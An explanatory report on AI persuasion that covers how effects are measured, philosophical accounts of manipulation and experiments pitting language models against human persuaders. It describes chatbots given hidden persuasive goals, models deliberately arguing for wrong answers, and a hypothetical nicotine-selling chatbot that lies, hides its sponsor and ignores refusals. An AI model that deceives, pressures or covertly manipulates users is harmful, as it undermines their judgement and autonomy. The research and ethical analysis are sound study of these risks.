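# AI persuasion for good and ill: health behaviour change and the manipulation of beliefs

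## What AI persuasion is and how its effects are measured

AI persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence system to change what people believe, how they judge something or what they do, through communication and without force. Most current research concerns chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. If a smoker doubts that she can quit, a chatbot might address her worries one at a time, explaining that patches can ease the craving and that one lapse need not end the attempt. Under different instructions, the same program could talk a voter into falsely believing that a candidate took a bribe. Both conversations rely on the ability to identify a person's particular objection and answer it. Researchers call such a capability dual-use because it serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

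Definitions of persuasion in psychology and political science largely agree. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as intentional, free of coercion and conveyed through symbols, typically language. The intention can be that of whoever sets the chatbot's goal, so the definition applies whether or not the software has intentions of its own. A recipe assistant that unintentionally puts someone off meat has influenced that person without persuading them in this sense. The claims used to persuade can be true or false. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, though accounts differ on exactly what counts.

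### How a chatbot comes to have a persuasive goal

These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text how to reply in ordinary language. Programmers don't write the replies or the rules for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers pass very large amounts of data through a network of simple connected units, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. For an LLM, a mistake is a bad guess about how a piece of text continues. This training gives the model a general ability to produce plausible text, including arguments for almost any position. Further training, called post-training, then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

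The easiest way to give a model a persuasive goal is through its system prompt, the standing instructions that its deployer writes and users usually never see. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, based their prompt on training materials from earlier experiments on persuasive conversation. They told the chatbot to write at an eighth-grade reading level, acknowledge people's emotions and anticipate counter-arguments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave their chatbot the hidden goal of arguing against each user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the conversation offered a natural opening. A team mostly from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026),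 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, compared two prompts that set a covert goal. In one, they told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they left the method open but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

A developer can also use post-training to give a model the goal of persuading people, for instance by rewarding replies that change their beliefs or behaviour more. The tendency to persuade is then part of the model, with no written instruction for anyone to find.

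### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

To say that a chatbot persuaded someone leaves open what changed. Researchers separate four outcomes.

| Outcome | What it is | The smoker | The voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A judgement of how likely something is to be true | "Patches would make quitting easier" | "The candidate took a bribe" |
| Attitude | An overall evaluation of something as good or bad | "Quitting would be good for me" | "She is a bad candidate" |
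| Intention | A plan to act | "I will stop on Monday" | "I will vote for her opponent" |
| Behaviour | An act that others could observe | Not smoking | Casting the vote |

This report follows the definitions of belief, attitude and behaviour in *Beliefs and Belief-to-Behavior Inferences*, by Granados Samayoa and Albarracín (2025). When critics offered "Japanese cars are good" as an example of a belief, Granados Samayoa and Albarracín replied that it is an attitude, because it places the cars on a scale from good to bad. They also distinguish a behaviour, such as studying, from its results, such as a grade. Self-reports of behaviour can be wrong, so smoking trials often measure verified abstinence, which means that a biological test has confirmed the person has not smoked.

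A change in the first row of the table does not always lead to a change in the last, because the effect can stop at any step between them.

An attitude depends on many beliefs, some of which affect it little. *When Information Affects Attitudes* distinguishes focal beliefs, which people describe as central to their view, from distal beliefs, which are relevant to the issue but which they never mentioned. For example, a voter who dislikes a candidate for her position on abortion can stop believing that she took bribes and still like her no better.

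In the theory of planned behaviour, a standard model in health psychology that *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* sets out, a person's intention to act depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they perceive, and how easy or hard they think it would be. A smoker may be wholly in favour of quitting and still not plan to quit, because everyone at work smokes or because she is sure she would fail.

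Then there are the people who do form a plan and don't carry it out. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross-section*, review two ways of sizing this intention–behaviour gap. The more intuitive one counts heads:

gap = people who intended to act and did not ÷ all people who intended to act

For physical activity, one analysis put the gap between intention and behaviour at 46%. By another measure, intention accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in physical activity. Both figures come from comparing people who already differ in their intentions, so they are little help in predicting what happens when someone tries to raise an intention. Experiments that do this are a better guide to persuasion. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)* cites a review of 47 such experiments, in which a medium-to-large change in intention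 led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

Some of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from how the two are measured. If a survey asks whether people intend to exercise regularly over the next six months and then counts their minutes of exercise last week, it is measuring two different things. Jekauc and colleagues recommend that both measures share the same target, action, context and time.

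The rest is real, since behaviour has many causes besides what a person thinks. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín give the example of flu vaccination. Past vaccination predicted vaccination in the current year with a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The false belief that the vaccine causes flu predicted skipping it more weakly, at 0.30. Behaviour also depends on incentives and on access, including things a chatbot can't change, such as a clinic's opening hours.

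Behaviour can also change without a change in opinion. Someone who already supports a cause may need only a prompt to act on it. Political scientists call this mobilisation and distinguish it from persuading the unconvinced. A study that measures only attitudes will miss it. Similarly, a message designed to change one outcome may do little to change another. Albarracín and Zhou (2025), in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, propose using information about likelihoods to change beliefs, evaluative information or emotional experience to change attitudes, and instruction and practice to change behaviour. They expect the strategy that most closely matches the outcome to work best on people with no prior view, and to provoke resistance in people who already hold the opposite view. Much of this is still hypothesis, because few studies have compared the strategies directly.

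### The before-and-after experiment

Much of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit participants, assign each of them a message or conversation, and question them before and after it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed the usual sequence:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement, here a policy position, from 0 to 100.
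2. A computer assigns participants to groups at random.
3. One group has a text conversation with a persuader. The control group chats with an LLM about a neutral, non-political topic.
4. Everyone rates the same statement again.
5. Months later the researchers contact the participants and ask once more.

The control group is needed because ratings also change for reasons unrelated to persuasion. People reconsider when asked the same question twice, and those who first chose an extreme number tend to move back towards the middle. Random assignment makes these changes about equal in both groups, so the difference between the groups isolates the effect of the conversation.

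In some studies the chatbot argues for a statement with one person and against it with the next, and the researchers then need a common direction. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, use a simple formula:

movement = (rating after − rating before) × s

Here s is +1 when the chatbot argues for the statement and −1 when it argues against it. A participant who starts at 70, hears the chatbot argue against the statement and ends at 60 scores (60 − 70) × (−1) = +10, a shift of ten points towards the chatbot's position.

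What an experiment measures depends on what its control group does. If the control group has a neutral chat, the difference between the groups is the whole effect of the persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that leaned to one side, so their comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Results from these two designs are not comparable, even on the same 0–100 scale.

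The design has known weaknesses. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly. A follow-up months later is a partial check on this, since the wish to please a researcher should not last that long. But only some participants return, so the researchers have to find out whether the two groups lost similar people. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation also do not show how beliefs changed during it, so Moore and colleagues asked for a new rating after every message from the chatbot.

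A cheaper method is to show people a message and ask how persuasive they find it. Chen and colleagues warn against this because these ratings rarely track the message's measured effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) treats them as a proxy and uses them only where a study has no measure closer to real change.

Measuring behaviour takes more work. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot ask participants to sign a real petition. They counted only people who said they were willing, went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the campaign and clicked to sign. Other studies let participants give away part of their payment. These acts are real but require little effort or money,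 and someone who signs a petition at the end of a survey may be no closer to quitting smoking.

### Reading the size of an effect

Suppose 200 people rate the statement "The flu vaccine is worth having" from 0 to 100. Half then discuss it with a persuasive chatbot, and the other half chat about gardening.

| Invented example | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 50 | 59 | +9 |
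| Gardening chat | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The effect is 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points (pp). The same unit is also used for the difference between two percentages, which can give a different number for the same experiment. If 55% of the first group and 46% of the second end up above the midpoint, the effect on the share in favour is 9 pp. A person who moves from 48 to 52 adds to that share, but one who moves from 10 to 40 doesn't.

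Many studies use other scales, such as five boxes from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To compare effects across scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. If the SD in the invented example is 28 points, the effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 SD. An effect of 0.3 boxes on the five-box scale, with an SD of 1.2 boxes, is also 0.25 SD. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. But the result also depends on how much the participants disagree to begin with, so the same 7-point movement would count as medium (0.5 SD) in a group with an SD of 14.

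### Assignment, exposure and reach

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. In a survey experiment, nearly everyone assigned to a conversation with an AI has it, because the researchers pay them to. Outside such experiments, people ignore the app or talk about something else.

In another invented case, researchers offer a quitting chatbot to 1,000 smokers and withhold it from 1,000 others. Only 400 of the first group use it. After six months 90 people in the first group and 50 in the second have quit, so the intention-to-treat effect is 9% − 5% = 4 pp. Dividing this by the share who took up the offer gives an estimated effect on users of 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 pp. This is fairer than comparing the 400 users with the 600 who ignored the offer, because smokers who open a quitting app are probably keener to quit. The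 estimate is valid only if the offer did nothing for those who ignored it and nobody in the second group got hold of the chatbot. Velez and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment, counting as exposed anyone who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side.

Both figures are useful, because the 10 pp measures the chatbot's effect on the people who use it and the 4 pp measures the effect a health service would get by offering it.

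The same reasoning scales up to whole populations. Chen and colleagues borrow a two-step account from the political scientist John Zaller: people must first receive a message, and only then can they accept it. As a first approximation,

total influence = number of people reached × average effect on each

In an invented example, a chatbot that changes the minds of 10 in every 100 people and talks to 2,000 changes 200 minds, while one that changes only 1 in 100 but talks to five million changes 50,000. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that for digital content in general, exposure varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. This applies to both helpful and harmful persuasion. A free stop-smoking chatbot with a modest effect could produce more ex-smokers than excellent counselling that few people attend.

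Multiplying the effect per conversation by the size of the audience assumes that the effect stays the same as the audience grows, and it may not. People who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot in a paid survey may be easier to persuade than people who encounter one in daily life. A company that makes its chatbot argue harder to increase the effect per conversation may also drive users away.

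### What each kind of study can show

Theoretical work can say what would make a given conversation manipulative. It can't say how often such conversations happen or whether they succeed.

Survey experiments are the best way to identify what makes a conversation persuasive, because researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the model, its instructions or the truth of its claims. They show how much a conversation changes people's views, but not whether people would have it without being paid. Health trials also assign people at random, but follow them for weeks or months and can measure behaviour. However, quitting programmes often combine the chatbot with reminders and other support, so it may be unclear which part caused any effect.

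Field experiments randomise people while they go about their ordinary activities, so the results reflect both reach and effect. However, the effects are often small and take large samples to detect. Observing how people use chatbots, for instance by counting how often they bring up an election, gives the most direct evidence on reach. But without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell what those conversations changed.

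Tests of safeguards check whether a model refuses an instruction to mislead, or whether a warning makes people harder to persuade. A good result applies only to the forms of misuse that the testers tried, and someone determined to mislead people will look for others.

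## Theory: what separates helpful persuasion from manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction fits clear cases, such as a chatbot that explains to a smoker how nicotine patches work or one that lies to sell her cigarettes, but a good deal of influence fits neither description. Nagging and guilt trips, for example, need not involve false statements, yet most people would still call them manipulative.

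*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Robert Noggle substantially revised in 2026, separates the question of how to identify manipulation from the question of when and why it is wrong. Philosophers have settled neither question, but their examples are a good guide to what can go wrong in a conversation.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation works by bypassing a person's reason. This old idea best fits subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a message flashes past too fast to notice and the viewer buys a Coke without having weighed anything up. It fits ordinary tactics less well. Someone who is being guilt-tripped does think about what to do, so on a strict reading nothing has bypassed his reason. A looser reading, which counts any non-rational influence, would make it manipulative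 to dress smartly for a job interview or to show smokers graphic pictures of dangers they already know about. Treating emotion as part of reason doesn't help, because someone still has to say which emotional appeals are manipulative. Some philosophers have therefore abandoned the idea of bypassing. Massimo Renzo, for instance, argues that manipulators use people's reasoning against them.

Another approach treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of it. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago is a clear example of a manipulator on this account, since he leads Othello into false beliefs about his wife and unwarranted jealousy. Cases like emotional blackmail are more difficult for this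 account. A man who says he will end a friendship unless he gets a loan may mean it, and the friend who lends him the money may be right about the facts and about how much the friendship matters.

Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whether the standard is the influencer's own view of the facts or the facts themselves. A counsellor who overstates a risk because she believes a faulty study isn't manipulating anyone by the first standard, but she may be by the second.

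Emotional blackmail is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than argument but weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a medical example in 1986. A doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him, and the patient, intimidated but not convinced, agrees to take it. But this account doesn't cover Iago, who can mislead Othello without any pressure by leaving a handkerchief in the right place. Most writers who connect manipulation with pressure claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people.

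Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation is always hidden. They imagine someone who loves martinis but thinks she ought not to drink. In one story, her friends parade martinis in front of her until she gives in. She can see what they are doing and take it into account, so the choice is still hers. In another, friends who know she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will probably see them. She stays sober and never learns of the plan. Susser and colleagues think only the friends who posted the articles manipulated her, although they told her nothing false and she did what she herself thought best.

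A teenager who openly nags a parent for a new phone seems to be a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that open pressure is coercion if the parent can't resist it, and that a parent who could resist but gives in has done so for a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it means that nagging, peer pressure and blatant guilt trips are not manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with how people use the word.

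Another objection is that nobody can disclose everything about how a message works. Susser and colleagues answer that people can rely on reasonable assumptions. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a packet can work out that the health authorities want to put her off smoking. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, the influence would count as hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

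No account covers every example, and some philosophers have stopped looking for one that does. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, with no sharp boundary. Noggle later proposed that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty belief or feeling (trickery) or an action against one's better judgement (pressure).

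AI makes it more pressing to settle whether manipulation has to be intentional. Susser and colleagues hold that it does, but a developer who rewards a model for changing people's minds may end up with one that exaggerates or induces guilt, though nobody chose those tactics. Michael Klenk's account deals with this case best. He describes manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether a method shows people genuine reasons. A company that trained a chatbot to persuade and never checked how it did so would be careless in this sense.

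### Google DeepMind's framework: process and outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, draws on these debates to define persuasion and manipulation in AI-generated text. Both definitions cover output that is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Such output is rational persuasion if it works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulation if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Manipulation in this sense requires neither secrecy nor intent, so it can include an open guilt trip or a manipulative tendency that a model acquired in training.

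The framework also distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage that a method of persuasion does to someone's autonomy or judgement. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. Either can occur without the other, as these examples adapted from the paper show.

| | Good outcome | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion (no process harm) | Sound reasons lead someone to eat better | The same reasons lead someone else into an eating disorder |
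| Manipulation (process harm) | A coach shames a client into exercise that improves his health | A chatbot convinces a user that they have no friends, and they harm themselves |

El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories might help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. They also expected manipulation to lead to bad outcomes, since it makes people less able to choose well. But Akbulut and colleagues later found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Counting those tactics in a transcript can measure process harm, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect on the user.

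El-Sayed and colleagues also rank persuasive techniques by their risk of process harm, with deception and tactics such as fearmongering at the top, building rapport and seeming human in the middle, and personalisation at the bottom. If a traveller is in a hurry, telling them that the train is faster than the car is personalised and fair. But personalisation can make a riskier technique more effective, for instance by directing frightening messages at someone prone to anxiety.

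The hardest phrase to apply is the one about exploiting biases. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Some people argue that since the surgeon has to put it one way or the other, picking the more persuasive version can't be manipulative. Noggle's encyclopedia entry disputes this by comparing it to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. A chatbot can give both figures, but it still has to put one first.

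Real conversations also mix helpful persuasion and manipulation. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. Judging each move is therefore more useful than labelling the whole conversation.

### Five working tests

Taken together, the accounts suggest five things to check.

| Test | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Are the claims true, and do they add up to an accurate picture? |
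| Openness about the aim | Does the person know what the persuader wants, and on whose behalf? |
| Consent to the goal | Did the person choose the goal or agree to it? |
| Service to the person's own interests | Is the change likely to be good for this person, given what they care about? |
| Freedom to refuse | Can they say no, or leave, without a penalty? |

Truthfulness comes from the trickery account. It has to cover the overall picture because people can be misled by statements that are each true, which is called paltering. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) goes further and argues that someone can be manipulated with sound arguments for a true conclusion. In Breakey's example, Anna is defending her pro-choice position to Bob. She knows facts about fetal development that would make him wary, thinks his wariness would be mistaken, and deliberately withholds the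 facts. Breakey argues that this is manipulation if Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to hold anything back. Leaving something out because time is short is different, and so is a salesperson's one-sided pitch, which the customer knows to expect.

The idea that persuaders should be open about their aim comes from the hidden-influence account of manipulation. Breakey proposes a "sunlight test" that extends this idea to methods, so that a tactic is suspect if it would stop working once the other person understood it.

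Consent is separate from openness, since a chatbot can announce a goal that nobody asked it to pursue. Consent matters because of autonomy, the ability to run one's own life, which several philosophers think manipulation damages.

The test of interests covers outcome harm, but it can't identify manipulation by itself, because manipulation can benefit the person manipulated, as when the friends with the calorie articles helped the drinker.

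The requirement that users be free to refuse comes from the account of manipulation as pressure. A chatbot can pressure a user by returning to a subject after the user has said no or, as El-Sayed and colleagues suggest, by threatening to end the conversation unless the user complies.

### A thought experiment: three chatbots and one smoker

Imagine a woman who has smoked for twenty years and wants to be free of nicotine altogether. She might meet any of three chatbots.

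The honest counsellor on a health service's website asks why she wants to stop. It describes the risks accurately, admits that many attempts fail, and suggests a plan. When she says that's enough for today, it drops the subject.

The frightening counsellor is on the same website and has the same goal. It tells her that she will almost certainly have lung cancer within five years unless she quits smoking this week. When she hesitates, it asks her to picture telling her children she has cancer, and it keeps returning to that scene after she asks it to stop.

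A company that makes nicotine pouches runs the third chatbot, which calls itself an independent stress coach. It uses the same techniques. It tells her that she will almost certainly lose her job if she gives up nicotine, asks her to imagine telling her children the news, and keeps pressing her until she signs up for a monthly supply of pouches.

| Test | Honest counsellor | Frightening counsellor | Nicotine seller |
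|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Passes | Fails: it exaggerates the danger | Fails: it exaggerates the danger |
| Openness about the aim | Passes | Passes on the aim, but hides its method | Fails: it hides who it works for |
| Consent to the goal | Passes | Passes | Fails: she wanted to stop using nicotine |
| Her own interests | Passes | Passes if she quits and comes to no other harm | Fails: she stays dependent and pays for it |
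| Freedom to refuse | Passes | Fails: it ignores her request to stop | Fails: it ignores her refusals |

The tests disagree about the frightening counsellor. It passes if all that matters is whether the user asked for help, or whether she quit. On the trickery account, it is wrong because it makes her more afraid than the danger warrants. The same sentence would be a fair warning if she really were almost certain to develop cancer within five years, so the appeal to emotion isn't itself the fault. Susser and colleagues would also object, because although she knows what the chatbot is trying to get her to do, she takes its figure for an honest estimate and so misunderstands how it is influencing her.

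The tests disagree in other ways in two variations of this case. Suppose a shop's chatbot, under the shop's own name, accurately describes pouches and sells them to an adult who wants them. It may fail the test of interests, because buying them might leave her worse off, and pass the other four. The shop hasn't manipulated her. Now suppose a health agency pays for a recipe assistant to slip accurate facts about smoking into its answers to her. The facts are probably good for her and easy to ignore, but she never agreed to the campaign and doesn't know about it, as in the case of the calorie articles.

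The tests detect different faults, so adding up passes and failures would be a mistake. Falsehood, a hidden aim and pressure are signs of manipulation, and one of them can be enough. Failing only the test of interests suggests harm without manipulation. A persuader who is honest and open but pursues a goal the other person never chose can instead be criticised for paternalism.

### The paternalism objection

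Paternalism is interfering with someone, against their will, for their own good. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, argues that it is wrong because paternalists replace the other person's judgement with their own, which they believe is better. Giving someone reasons normally doesn't do this, since it leaves the judgement to them.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust in their ability to decide, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is theirs to settle. A general-purpose assistant that raised smoking every time a smoker asked about train times might do all of this without saying anything untrue. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai, accepts that giving reasons can be objectionable but argues that the wrong lies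 in acting against the person's will.

That explanation also suggests the best defence of the quit-smoking counsellor. A smoker who seeks help to quit has chosen the goal herself, so the counsellor is serving her will. Cholbi likewise holds that consent negates paternalism. This defence works well for services that people seek out, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that contacts parents who haven't vaccinated their child and never asked to discuss it. Such a chatbot might still be justified on other grounds, particularly as vaccination also protects other people.

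Consenting to a goal also does not mean consenting to every means of reaching it. Cholbi counts withholding information for someone's benefit as paternalism, so a counsellor that hid the failure rate of quit attempts to keep a smoker's spirits up would be acting paternalistically even if she had asked for its help. If she changes her mind in the second week and decides to cut down instead of stopping, a counsellor that keeps pressing her to stop no longer has her consent.

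Cholbi thinks paternalism is worse the more it displaces someone's agency and the more mistrust it shows, but that a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Refusing birthday presents to encourage a friend to be thrifty is a mild case. Disabling the pop-up adverts on his computer so that he spends less is more serious.

The opposite error is to treat an unwise choice as proof of manipulation. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called various sales practices manipulative, the critic Sarah Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Some smokers know the risks and keep smoking because they enjoy it. A health service that assumed the tobacco industry had tricked them all would show them the disrespect that critics of paternalism object to.

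### Can a good outcome excuse deception?

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Someone who takes this view can approve of the interrogator's choice and still say an honest method would have been better if one had been available.

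Noggle's encyclopedia entry gives an example closer to smoking. A woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend is supporting a choice she made freely, much as a counsellor might support a smoker who is about to relapse. Many people would forgive the friend, but it still seems that he should have looked for an honest way to help.

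Wilkinson, in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, makes the strongest case for allowing some manipulation in public health. California's health department once paid for an advert in which a glamorous man at a black-tie event lights a cigarette, and it wilts as a beautiful woman walks towards him. The voiceover calls cigarettes a leading cause of impotence without saying how likely impotence is. Wilkinson considers this manipulative but points out that tobacco companies had spent years presenting smoking as manly and sexy. The advert might prompt men to think for themselves, which would increase their autonomy. Even if it only replaces one manipulation with another, they are healthier, though no freer than before.

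This defence applies only if there is manipulation to counter. It would not cover a breast-screening campaign that played on mothers' guilt because, as far as Wilkinson knows, nobody had successfully manipulated women against screening. The health campaign also must not use worse methods than its opponents, and Wilkinson considers a lie about health effects worse than a wordless cowboy in a cigarette advert. The defence is also weaker if an honest message could have freed people from the manipulation.

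The frightening counsellor doesn't meet these conditions. Its claim about cancer is a lie about health effects, and the smoker has already decided to quit, so she needs help doing it. Doctors once debated whether they could exaggerate a treatment's chances of success to get patients to accept it, but under modern medical ethics they should not. A rare emergency might justify an exception, but routine counselling does not.

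There is also a practical problem with excusing a false figure because it led to a good outcome. The outcome is known only afterwards, but whoever writes the chatbot's instructions has to decide beforehand whether to use the figure, for every smoker who will use the chatbot. The figure may frighten one smoker into quitting. Another may conclude that the damage is already done and there is no point in stopping, and a third may find out that the figure was false and stop believing the health service about anything else.

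## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

The impact of persuasive chatbots, for good or ill, depends partly on how they compare with the people who already do this work, such as canvassers, salespeople and stop-smoking counsellors. A chatbot that only equals them will mainly make persuasion cheaper, but if it outdoes them, a campaign or a health service can't match it just by hiring better people. The first experiments found little difference between AI and humans, but the largest recent ones found AI clearly more persuasive.

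### Early results: about as good as people

In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomized experiments on early AI systems, with almost 54,000 participants. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, which summarises their review, AI and human communicators did about equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing intentions.

Early large language models were also about as persuasive as ordinary people. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run in late 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Americans read an argument for a policy, written by a model or another participant, while a control group read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing. The AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points out of 100, and the human ones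 by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the figures were 1.8 and 2.4. Neither difference between AI and human messages was statistically significant. About 94% of the people who read an AI message about guns thought a human had written it, though they rated its author as more logical and less inclined to tell stories.

A persuader who sends only one message can't answer the reader's objections, so Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) set up live debates for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Each of 900 participants debated either another participant or GPT-4, and had to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent saw the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

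When GPT-4 had participants' personal details, their odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between humans. Salvi and colleagues also express this as GPT-4 being the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could have been chance. People who received the same details about their opponents did not benefit.

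Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error, and that the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07). This weakened the earlier evidence that GPT-4 was persuasive because it tailored its arguments. The personalised version still beat the human debaters, but it is unclear how much of its advantage came from personalisation.

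The debate format also limits what the result shows. Having to argue a side seems to have hardened people's views, since participants in every condition except personalised GPT-4 tended to move away from their opponent's position. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than the humans did, which later experiments suggest was a serious disadvantage.

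### Paying people to persuade

Another problem with the early comparisons is that the humans had little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025, often cited under its former first author, Philipp Schoenegger), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. For each question, the persuader received a hidden instruction to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

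Quiz takers chose the answer that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude led by 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and by 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. Claude had less room to lead on right answers because quiz takers already followed the human persuaders 85% of the time.

| Share of answers correct | Claude | Human persuaders |
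|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. From that baseline, the better persuader raised accuracy more when it was honest and lowered it more when it was dishonest.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that, mostly because people became harder to mislead. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude less often afterwards. Those who had the same experience with a human persuader showed no such drop, which is some evidence that the first group weren't simply warier people. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found no significant overall lead over the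 humans, although DeepSeek was better at misleading people. This comparison is weaker because they reused the human results from the first experiment.

Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies comparing LLMs with humans, including these three, after a search that ended in May 2025. Across 17,422 participants, the average difference was only 0.02 SD in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages that fit the data) from −0.05 to 0.09. But the results varied much more between studies than chance would produce, with AI doing better than humans in some and worse in others.

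Five of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven, participants read one message and couldn't reply. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model, the topic and the format together, AI did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. They warn that this analysis may be fitting noise, because it estimates five effects from twelve results. The meta-analysis fairly summarises the early work, but it couldn't show how a newer model would compare with skilled human persuaders in live conversation.

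### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues, a team largely from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to give the human persuaders every advantage. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, the conversations were by text, each about one of ten British policy proposals, and their median length was 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were instructed to provide a lot of information, the strategy that had been most effective in an earlier experiment with 19 models.

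The weakest human group were ordinary workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. To find the best of these workers, the researchers ran a four-round, three-week tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to take part in the experiment. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

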